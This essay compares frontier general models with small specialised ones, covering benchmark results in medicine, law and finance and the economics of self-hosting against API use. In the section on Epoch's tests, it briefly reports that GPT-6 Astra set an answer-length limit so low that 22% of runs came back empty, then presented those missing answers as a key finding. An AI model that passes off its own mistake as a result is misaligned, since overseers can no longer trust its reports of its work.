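Most of the results so far come from teams that set out to build a specialised model and picked a task that suited one. The case for the largest models rests on other kinds of work, and partly on the revenue that work could bring in. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where frontier ability is very profitable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. If they are right, small models could take over most office paperwork and still miss most of that revenue.

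All three write for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their benchmark, GDPx, consists of very hard tasks in eleven such fields. The best model scored 12%, and open-weight models did clearly worse than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

The benchmark can't test the forecast about revenue, though. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models solve less than a fifth of the time, and they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, which produce a lot of routine paperwork. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those tasks don't show a lead for any model.

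### Why size should help

A model stores facts in its parameters. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model can store two bits per parameter, so an eight-billion-parameter model can hold about 2 gigabytes and a trillion-parameter model about 250. Common facts appear thousands of times in the training text and fit easily into either. A rare drug reaction may appear only a few times, and a small model is less likely than a large one to store it. Specialised training helps if the rare fact belongs to the speciality. Retrieval can also supply it, but only if the system searches for the right information.

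Large general models may also handle cases that specialised training didn't cover better than small models do. RegGenome's model did much worse on unfamiliar categories than on those it had learned, and narrow training can make a model forget general skills that unusual cases require. On *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open-weight Gemma model, averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. It fell further behind on open-ended work, scoring 81.7% on management plans, while the leading general models reached about 96% on tasks of this kind. Salesforce's Koa also trailed GPT-5.5 on a public customer-service benchmark.

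The third advantage grows with the length of the task, much as passing every marking criterion gets harder when there are more of them. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then over n steps:

chance of success = p^n

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. This 54-point gap comes from a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which a test would need more than 500 questions to detect with much confidence. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), where p is its reliability on each step, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks ten times as long.

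This formula is usually too pessimistic, because agents can notice and fix mistakes. A 99% accurate model that fixes nine in ten of its errors does as well as a 99.9% accurate model that fixes none, so good checking can make up for a weaker model. Errors also tend to cluster in the hardest tasks. Harvey's legal benchmark has about 60 criteria per task, and Claude Opus 4.7 met 91.1% of them in Fireworks' test. It fully passed 14 tasks in a hundred, but would have passed fewer than one in a hundred if its failures had been independent.

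### A medical study of general and specialised products

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two specialised products that answer doctors' clinical questions (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI).

Each system answered 500 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against physicians' criteria. The researchers also tested the systems, along with Google Search's AI Overview, on 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal GPT service during routine care. Three clinicians from a panel of twelve scored each answer to these queries from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without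 knowing which system had written it.

The first two columns below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The clinicians' ratings come from the journal's published *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies.

| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
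| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The clinicians' ratings show a clearer gap between the general models and the clinical products, and all twelve raters ranked the general models higher. But the raters often disagreed about individual answers, usually by a single point. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

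No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, so the ratings don't show that the clinical products were more dangerous. OpenEvidence lost most on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. If raters gave a refusal 2 points on average, the queries UpToDate answered would average about 3.44, close to the general models' scores. A doctor may prefer a refusal to a doubtful answer, but a refusal still leaves the question unanswered.

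### The reviewers' objections and the later dispute

An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used older models and had no clinicians' ratings. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, that an OpenAI model did the grading and that another was among the top performers. The exam questions and HealthBench were also public, so the general models might have been trained on them.

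The researchers responded by adding the hospital queries, which had never been public, and having models from three companies grade HealthBench by majority vote. In the second round, they agreed with the reviewer that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence. They also dropped their statistical comparison of the two groups, because two products and three models are too few to represent whole categories.

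One remaining objection is that the researchers tested the clinical products and the general models differently. They reached the general models through APIs, with search switched on. The clinical products had no public API, so the researchers typed questions into a browser, where hidden instructions or length limits may have affected the answers. A second reviewer raised another objection, citing NOHARM, a clinical safety benchmark on which a medical model narrowly beat the best general one.

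Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology after the study was published. The company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, been turned down and failed to disclose this. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate objected to the small sample, which others can't reproduce, and to the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for the right answers. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, reports that OpenEvidence also complained that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions. That complaint applies to the two public tests but not to the hospital queries.

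Two outside experts told Spichak that the hospital queries were the most convincing part of the study. One, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that clinicians may have favoured the general models for their more fluent writing.

A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* adds that the preprint used data from OpenEvidence's own platform and tested newer rivals, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each study therefore took its questions from people already using the kind of system that won. Clinicians may well ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a medical reference tool, so both results could be right for the users of each system.

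The dispute has little to do with model size. Dennstädt's headline in *Medicine* calls the losing products "specialized small language models", but their makers don't publish the architecture or the underlying model, so either product could run on a very large one. Both are also hosted services, so a win for them would not have supported self-hosting. The study is good evidence that a specialist label doesn't guarantee better answers, but weak evidence about what a small model can do with the right training.

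Answer quality may not determine commercial value either. Investors had valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion before the study appeared. A paediatrician told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from frontier models, partly because of its layout and references. The study didn't compare citation quality, an omission one reviewer criticised.

### Giving both models the sources

To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers need two models that differ only in their training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but noted that the models also differed in age, architecture and scale. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing MedGemma with the general Gemma model it came from, both with 27 billion parameters.

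The models had to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier research. In one condition, they had only the title and reasoned from memory. In another, they also had the abstracts of all the underlying studies. In a third, they used an ordinary search that returned five abstracts per query, some of them irrelevant. Three language models compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5.

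| Model | From memory | With search results | With all the right abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.27 | 2.53 | 2.72 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.17 | 2.68 | 2.72 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.58 |

MedGemma's lead over Gemma was 0.40 when both models answered from memory and 0.14 when both had the right abstracts. The 0.14 lead falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), so some advantage may remain. With search results the lead was 0.31, though the margins of error overlap. Medical training may therefore still help when the search is imperfect, as it usually is in practice. But the sources mattered more than the training, since Gemma with the abstracts easily beat MedGemma without them.

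The abstracts also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger models. Gemini's lead over the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.63 to 0.44. The remaining lead may reflect a better ability to weigh evidence, but Gemini had some advantage because the researchers had used it to choose which meta-analyses to include, and a larger Gemini model was one of the judges.

Gemini handled false sources no better than the small models did, although it had shown that it knew more about the subjects. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, every model wrote a false conclusion and scored about 1.

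### A nine-billion-parameter model on legal assignments

In spring 2026, a Stanford student project trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than Harvey or Fireworks had used, on 875 tasks from Harvey's legal benchmark and tested it on 188 others. No version fully passed any task, which suggests a true success rate below about 1.6%. Kimi K2.6 without extra training had passed 11 of 100 tasks in Fireworks' test. The two tests used different tasks, and the students used a cheaper judge than the benchmark's usual one, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain.

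The results are more encouraging when measured by the share of criteria met. The untrained model met 40.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on successful examples didn't help, but GRPO raised the share to 67.5%, which closed 60% of the gap to GPT-5.5's 85.5%. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same model judged the attempts in both training and the final test.

The students got slightly better results without training the model, by building a harness that sorted the tasks by type, linked statements to source documents and had the model check and correct its drafts. In that harness the untrained model met 69.1% of the criteria, while GPT-5.5's score fell to 75.6%, perhaps because the fixed procedure hindered it. Good software can supply much of the method that a small model lacks, but here it didn't make the drafts complete. A lawyer still has a lot to add to a memo that meets two-thirds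 of its criteria, and finding what is missing may take as long as writing it.

### Frontier models on long, open-ended work

The research group Epoch AI tested frontier models on its own work, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It marked the results by the standard it applies to staff, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

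Some of the failures were errors of judgement that a checklist might not catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November and again found that none of the six met Epoch's standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

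Epoch didn't test small specialised models, so its results don't measure how far the largest models lead. They do show that for some valuable work no available model is good enough to use without a person. A company might still pay for the best one because its drafts need less correction.

Direct comparisons of size on long tasks are rare because developers don't disclose the sizes of their closed models, but the tiers they sell them in are a rough guide. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* covers assignments in banking, law and consulting that take a professional several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and Opus 5.5, from a higher tier, scored 73.5%, each with a margin of error of about five points. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, from a cheaper line, scored 67.8%, about level with Fable 5.1's 68.6%. A buyer may not need a developer's top tier even for long work. But Sonnet could still be a very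 large model, so this doesn't show that a company could run an equivalent on a few processors.

### Short and repetitive work

Much business work is a single short step repeated thousands of times, so errors don't compound. Suppose a large model gets 99.9% of such tasks right and a small one 99%. The large model makes nine fewer mistakes per thousand tasks. If each mistake costs $5 to correct, the company should pay at most 4.5 cents more per task for the large model. If each mistake costs $1,000, it can justify paying up to $9 more per task.

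Very small models can be enough for some of this work, even in medicine. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier with 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests better than two much larger language models, one of them medical. The comparison was uneven because only the classifier had trained on the hospital's data, but other hospitals could also train a classifier on their own records. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. Its smallest version, with four billion parameters, needed about a five-hundredth of the computation used by the most computationally demanding model in the comparison.

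Difficult benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks that models can usually do, because their designers leave those tasks out. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Kan and colleagues looked for tasks that models usually fail. In a later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) accept that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

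Some professionals already divide their work this way. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A company could automate the same choice by passing only its hard cases to a larger model.

### Measuring the mix of work

The share of the market that needs the largest models depends on how much valuable work is long, unfamiliar or costly to get wrong. To measure this, researchers could take a random sample of tasks from companies in several industries and record what each task is worth, how many steps it takes and what a mistake costs. They would then give every task to both a well-prompted frontier model and a specialised small one, and have the company's staff judge the results blind against their normal standard.

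The assumption holds only if most of the value lies in jobs that only the frontier model does acceptably. Jobs that a small specialised model also does acceptably are evidence against it, even if the frontier model scores much higher on a benchmark. Jobs that neither model can do, like most of Epoch's, don't yet support either side. Nobody appears to have published a survey that sorts jobs into these groups.

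A single survey would also miss future demand, because companies don't send AI work that no model can do. If Kan and colleagues are right, much of the future revenue will come from that work. Researchers would have to repeat the survey as models improve and check whether small models can do the new work too.

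## What a specialised model costs to run

If a small model does a job acceptably, a company still has to find out whether it saves money. Providers quote prices per token, but a model with a lower price per token can cost more overall if it uses many more tokens for the same job.

### Tokens, tasks and correct answers

The cost of a task is the number of tokens the model reads multiplied by the input price, plus the number it writes multiplied by the output price. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25. Yet in Onit's test, Sonnet cost more per contract than Opus ($0.456 against $0.258) because it wrote far more tokens.

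A wrong answer also costs as much to produce as a right one. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore proposes this measure:

cost per correct answer = cost per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt is correct

A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs 2.5 cents per correct answer. One that costs 20 cents and succeeds 95% of the time costs about 21 cents. These figures assume that the company can recognise a right answer for free. If a person has to check every attempt at a cost of $2, the figures become $2.53 and $2.32, and the higher-priced model is slightly cheaper per correct answer.

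### How central providers keep their processors busy

A rented GPU costs the same per hour however many requests it handles, so the cost per request falls as it handles more. Patil (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* by sending requests at different rates to Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, and the GPU cost $6.98 an hour on Microsoft Azure.

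| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.56 seconds |

Utilisation here is the server's output as a share of its maximum, and the cost per token is the full-load cost divided by utilisation. One request a second around the clock is 2.6 million requests a month, more than many companies would ever send. That load used only about 4% of the GPU, so each token cost 24 times as much as at full load.

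A server can't run completely full while people are waiting for answers. In the test, 25 requests a second was the highest rate at which the first token arrived within 0.3 seconds in 99% of cases. A server can run fuller when the work isn't urgent. In Onit's test, batching raised the average wait for each contract from 132 to 314 seconds, but the whole job finished about eight times sooner.

A central provider needs much less spare capacity per customer than a company running its own model, because it pools demand from many customers. If one company sends an average of four requests a second at random times, the number typically varies by about two (the square root of four), or 50%. A hundred such companies together send an average of 400 a second, and the total typically varies by about 20, or 5%. Pooling helps less when customers are busy at the same hours, as offices in one region are,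 but a provider can have customers in several time zones.

It can also fill quiet hours with work that isn't urgent. Anthropic and Google currently charge half price for such work, and OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same discount.

### What a small model saves

The memory a model needs determines the smallest server that can run it, and so the bill a company pays even when no requests arrive. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an installation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. Even compressed to about four bits per parameter, its weights take up 465 gigabytes, so it needs at least four of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. At the paper's rate of $4 per GPU-hour, four B200s cost about $11,700 a month. An eight-billion-parameter model fits easily on one H100, which costs about $2,000 a month at the hourly rate in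 EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

On a nearly idle server, a model's size affects cost only by determining how many GPUs it needs. At one request a second, Patil found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 30 billion cost the same per token, because each ran on one GPU. Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, ran on two GPUs and cost twice as much.

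On a busy server, computation matters more. With both models compressed to eight bits per parameter, the Qwen model cost slightly less than Llama at full load ($0.21 against $0.24 per million output tokens) because it uses only three billion of its parameters for each token. Patil treats this as a suggestive result from a single pair of models.

Small models also answer faster, though by less than their size suggests. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports 2.15 milliseconds per token for a 1.7-billion-parameter model serving one user on a B300, one of NVIDIA's newest GPUs. It attributes more than a millisecond of that to software and other overheads that don't shrink with the model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a rival chip, so they have an interest in showing what GPUs waste. But Peng and colleagues' figures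 support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2, with 24 times as many active parameters, took about 5.4 milliseconds per token on its four GPUs, only 2.5 times as long as the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### The break-even volume for contracts

The cost of a task on a company's own server has two parts:

cost per task = hourly hardware cost ÷ (tasks per hour at full load × utilisation) + fixed monthly costs ÷ tasks per month

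Onit's two H200 GPUs cost $8.02 an hour together and processed contracts at a rate of 223 an hour, which gives the corrected figure of $0.036 per contract at full load. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheapest rival, cost $0.149. Leaving out fixed costs, the two are equal when

utilisation = 8.02 ÷ (223 × 0.149) ≈ 24%

A month has about 730 hours, so the server costs about $5,900 a month and can process up to 163,000 contracts in that time. It breaks even at 24% of that capacity, or about 39,000 contracts a month. The table adds the half-price batch rate and an assumed $10,000 a month for staff to run the system.

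| API price per contract | Staff cost per month | Servers | Break-even contracts per month | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.149 | None | 1 | 39,000 | 24% |
| $0.0745 | None | 1 | 79,000 | 48% |
| $0.149 | $10,000 | 1 | 106,000 | 65% |
| $0.0745 | $10,000 | 2 | 291,000 | 89% |

One server can never break even once staff costs and the API's batch discount are included. At full capacity, it would replace about $12,100 of API use, while the server and staff would cost about $15,900. Two servers break even at 291,000 contracts. Above 326,000, the company would need a third server and would again spend more than it would on the API until it reached about 370,000 contracts, unless it sent the extra contracts to an API.

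Few legal departments handle contracts on this scale. A department with 5,000 contracts a month would pay $745 for Gemini at full price, so that is the most it could save by running its own model. A software company could reach this scale by processing contracts for many customers, pooling their demand as a central provider does.

A smaller company can avoid most of the idle time by renting GPUs only when it has a batch of contracts to process. At full speed, 5,000 contracts would take about 22 hours and cost $180, compared with $372 at Gemini's batch rate. The $192 saved would not pay for much of an engineer's time. The company would also depend on finding available GPUs at a reasonable price.

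GPU rents can change quickly. Actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In June and July, Peng and colleagues found B200s advertised at $3.70 to $5.90 an hour. By late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $9.52. The two B200 figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the increase is large. H200 rents were rising too. If Onit's rent doubled, its break-even utilisation at the full API price would double to 48%, before staff costs. A company that had bought its GPUs would avoid the increase but wouldn't benefit if rents fell.

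The cost comparison depends even more on the rival model than on the server's rent. Claude Haiku 5.5, at about half a cent per contract, would be cheaper than Olava Extract even if Onit's server were always full. OpenAI charges the same prices for short inputs to its small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Nobody has published either model's accuracy on Onit's test. If either were accurate enough, this server would not be worthwhile on cost alone, however many contracts it processed.

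### The on-premise break-even study

A company that buys its hardware pays most of the cost at the start. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how long nine open-weight models would take to repay that cost, compared with five commercial APIs:

months to break even = price of the GPUs ÷ (monthly API bill for the same tokens − monthly electricity bill)

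| Open-weight model | GPUs | Price of GPUs | Tokens per month | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 127 million | 0.3–2.3 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 139 million | 3.9–30.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 4 A100s | $60,000 | 253 million | 4.3–34.0 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 507 million | 8.7–69.3 |

The RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card, and the A100 is an older data-centre GPU. The shortest times come from comparisons with Claude 4 Opus, which then cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The longest come from comparisons with GPT-5, which cost $1.25 and $10. Anthropic's current Opus model costs about a quarter as much as Claude 4 Opus, so the shortest times would now be nearly four times as long.

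Pan and colleagues assume that the hardware works at full capacity for eight hours every working day. Patil criticises this assumption, which undermines the study's advice that firms processing fewer than 10 million tokens a month should use models such as EXAONE. The study says these firms can break even in 0.3 to 3 months, but that holds only for a firm that processes about 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the GPT-5 bill would be about $71 a month, and a $2,000 graphics card would take about 29 months to pay for itself.

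Other assumptions also favour buying hardware. The calculation uses two output tokens for every input token, while most document work involves far more reading than writing. With the ratio reversed, EXAONE's break-even time against GPT-5 rises from 2.3 months to 3.9. At eight bits per parameter, EXAONE's weights would fill the card's 32 gigabytes and leave no room for the text the model is processing. The hardware cost covers the GPUs but not the computers around them. Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to future work.

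The finding that smaller models recover their hardware costs sooner is more reliable than the estimated number of months. Small models need much cheaper hardware, so the order would hold under almost any set of prices. The study used general models, but a specialised model of the same size and design would need about the same hardware to run. The cost of making the specialised model would be extra.

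### Estimates from 2026

Later estimates range from large savings to heavy losses. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that one company's very busy conversational assistant would cost $6 million a year to serve through a commercial API, compared with $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The hardware figure leaves out engineers, on-call staff, model development and shared systems, while the API figure uses list prices, which a customer that size could probably negotiate down. Even at half the list price, the company could spend $2.8 million a year on the omitted items before the saving disappeared.

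*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) finds the opposite. Its GPU costs about $2,200 a month and produces about 288 million tokens in that time at 70% utilisation. At the API prices the paper considers, $0.15 to $0.60 per million tokens, a company could buy those tokens for $43 to $173. The paper puts break-even at 3.7 to 14.9 billion tokens a month and concludes that a company would need more than one GPU to reach that volume.

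But adding GPUs wouldn't help, because each one adds the same cost and the same output. The company would have to get 13 to 52 times as much output from each GPU. That may be possible for a small model, since the GPU in the paper produces only about 160 tokens a second at full load. Patil got about 6,200 tokens a second from an H100 running an eight-billion-parameter model with large batches.

The cost of running a model on a consumer graphics card depends mostly on volume and input length. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a cost of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens for short requests, 40 to 230 times less than budget APIs. That counts only electricity, and spreading the price of the hardware over two years adds about ten times as much. In one comparison, an RTX 5090 would take 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens a day, but under ten months at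 30 million. Work with long retrieved documents makes break-even times 5 to 30 times longer.

Peng and colleagues, who work for Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that builds AI servers, studied real work rather than a benchmark. One developer wrote software for 28 days with Claude Opus through an API, then for 28 days with GLM on the company's own GPUs. The API bill was $8,785. The GPUs cost $10,752 if the developer's project paid for them around the clock, but only $2,560, less than a third of the API bill, if it paid for 160 hours and other users covered the rest. Whether the GPUs were cheaper than the API therefore depended on who paid for the idle time.

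This case also shows how misleading token prices can be. Claude's tokens cost an average of $0.57 per million, compared with $2.83 for GLM on shared GPUs. The main reason was caching, which lets a provider reuse its earlier processing of repeated text. Claude's software sent the same files again so often that 99.3% of its input qualified for a 90% discount. But Claude also processed about 17 times as many tokens as GLM, so its total bill was higher.

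The cheaper set-up produced more faults. Repairs made up 75% of saved code changes with GLM and 46% with Claude. Each change that wasn't a repair cost $66 with Claude, $28 with GLM on shared GPUs and $117 with GLM on dedicated ones. One developer did all the work and used different software in each period, so the models may not be the only cause of the gap in repairs. At the late-November B200 price, the GPUs would have cost about $25,600 if dedicated or $6,100 if shared, and sharing would still have been cheaper than the API.

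### Costs that comparisons leave out

Most published comparisons count only the cost of running a finished model. A company that specialises a model also has to pay for labels, which can be cheap if another model writes them. If each of Onit's training contracts supplied about 20 labels, its 89,517 labels came from roughly 4,500 contracts. Opus 4.6 could have labelled that many contracts for about $1,200, though checking the labels would cost more.

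Testing the model properly may be the larger expense. Onit's test used only 24 contracts. Using 384, or 16 times as many, would cut the uncertainty in its scores to about a quarter. Labelling those contracts would cost about $46,000 if two lawyers each spent an hour on every contract at $60 an hour. Olava saves at most $0.113 per contract against Gemini's full price, so it would have to process at least 400,000 contracts to recover that cost.

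The company must also spread the cost of training over the time it keeps the model. Suppose labels, training and testing cost $50,000. If the model lasts a year, this adds about $4,200 a month, and the break-even volume in the example with staff and the full API price rises from 106,000 contracts a month to 134,000. If the company replaces the model after six months at the same cost, the break-even volume rises to about 162,000, nearly the most the server can process in a month.

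Someone also has to watch for a fall in accuracy as new kinds of contract arrive. Checking 1% of 100,000 contracts a month, at two minutes each, would take 33 hours and cost about $2,000. A spare server would raise the break-even volume from 106,000 to 146,000. The company could avoid that cost by using an API when its main server fails, if it is allowed to send its contracts outside the company.

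API customers need a test set and regular checks too, and they have to test again when a provider replaces a model. A fair comparison counts only the extra work that a company's own model creates. For most companies that is mainly labelling, retraining and keeping the servers running.

### Renting an open model by the token

A company without enough work to keep a server busy can pay a hosting company by the token to use an open-weight model. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) gives prices from one such host, SambaNova.

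| Llama model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| 8 billion parameters | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 70 billion parameters | $0.60 | $1.20 |

At these prices, 10,000 requests of the length Patil tested would cost about $1 with the eight-billion-parameter model. Renting an H100 for a month at $2.74 an hour costs as much as 19.5 million such requests, or about seven per second continuously. Below that volume, the hosted model is cheaper even before the company pays anyone to maintain its own model.

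Renting by the token can also be cheaper for very large open models. Peng and colleagues list hosted GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Their developer used about 905 million tokens on Pegatron's shared GPUs. If nearly all were input tokens, as they were with Claude, a host would have charged about $1,300, half the cost of the shared GPUs. But Pegatron would have had to send its code to another company.

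These prices are for models that many customers share, and a specialised model may cost more. If the company made its model with LoRA, a host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and add each customer's small correction as requests arrive, so customers with different specialised models can still share a GPU. A fully fine-tuned model needs its own copy of all the weights. A host will usually want to rent out a whole GPU for it, so the customer again pays for idle time.

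A general small model from a central provider costs only a little more to run than the hosted eight-billion-parameter Llama. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same input price as Llama, but their output costs $0.50 per million tokens instead of $0.20. Processing a 30,000-token contract with 4,000 tokens of output costs 0.5 cents with either model and 0.4 cents with Llama. So a company with modest volumes has little reason to specialise a model to save on running costs, unless the cheap general models can't do the work.

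## Whether a specialised model's advantage lasts

A company that trains a specialised model pays much of the cost at the start and recovers it while the model is better or cheaper than the alternatives, which may not be for long. Frontier developers train each generation on more material than the last, including more law, finance and medicine, while the specialised model keeps the weights it had when training ended. If the next general model has learned the same field and also reasons better, the company must pay for another round of training or write off the first.

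### Two models that general models caught up with

Finance provides an early example. In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on a roughly equal mix of financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* reported that GPT-4, without special training in finance, beat BloombergGPT's published scores on most of the tests they shared. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size, so the result doesn't show how much of its lead came from scale and how much from newer training methods.

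Harvey's first custom model had a similar fate, although the evidence is less clear. OpenAI and Harvey built it together by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data to an OpenAI model, starting with case law from Delaware and then adding case law from the rest of the United States. Lawyers at ten large firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred its answers 97% of the time.

Harvey (2025) reported in May of that year that seven general models had, in less than a year, overtaken the system it originally tested on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. According to *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, by the investor-research firm Sacra, Harvey dropped a custom model that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made pointless, though Harvey's announcement did not say it had dropped one. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that Harvey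 planned to fine-tune other companies' leading models instead of building its own.

For the benchmark comparison, Harvey had fitted each of the seven models into its own software and optimised it there, so part of their lead over the older system may have come from a year's work on the software rather than from better models. BigLaw Bench also covers drafting and trial preparation, while the custom model specialised in case law. The general models may therefore have made a separate legal model unnecessary for Harvey without beating the custom model at case-law research.

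The longer trend on the benchmark is clearer. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models scored about 60% in the days of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and about 90% with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. One task asks a model to separate statements that are not hearsay from hearsay that a court will still admit. Many early models mixed up the two groups or reversed them, but most models now sort them correctly, especially with web search. A legal specialist model whose value came from knowing such rules would have lost that advantage within about two years.

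### Why Harvey went back to training

In 2026 Harvey started training its own models again, for work that general models could not yet do. When Harvey explained why, the strongest frontier models were completing less than 10% of the assignments in its new Legal Agent Benchmark. The top-ranked closed model cost roughly $50 and took more than 20 minutes per task. Harvey also wanted models that law firms could host in their own secure clouds.

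In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra says that better open-weight models made further training worthwhile for the first time. Harvey had needed OpenAI's cooperation to adapt a closed model, but it could download the open-weight Kimi K3.

General progress removed the need for Harvey's first custom model, but it also helped to justify the later ones by making smaller models good enough for more of the work. One run of a legal agent can involve hundreds of calls to models and tools, and Harvey says that sending all of them to the best frontier model is unsustainable. It calls a growing share of legal work "intelligence-saturated", meaning that a small or open-weight model can already do it comfortably.

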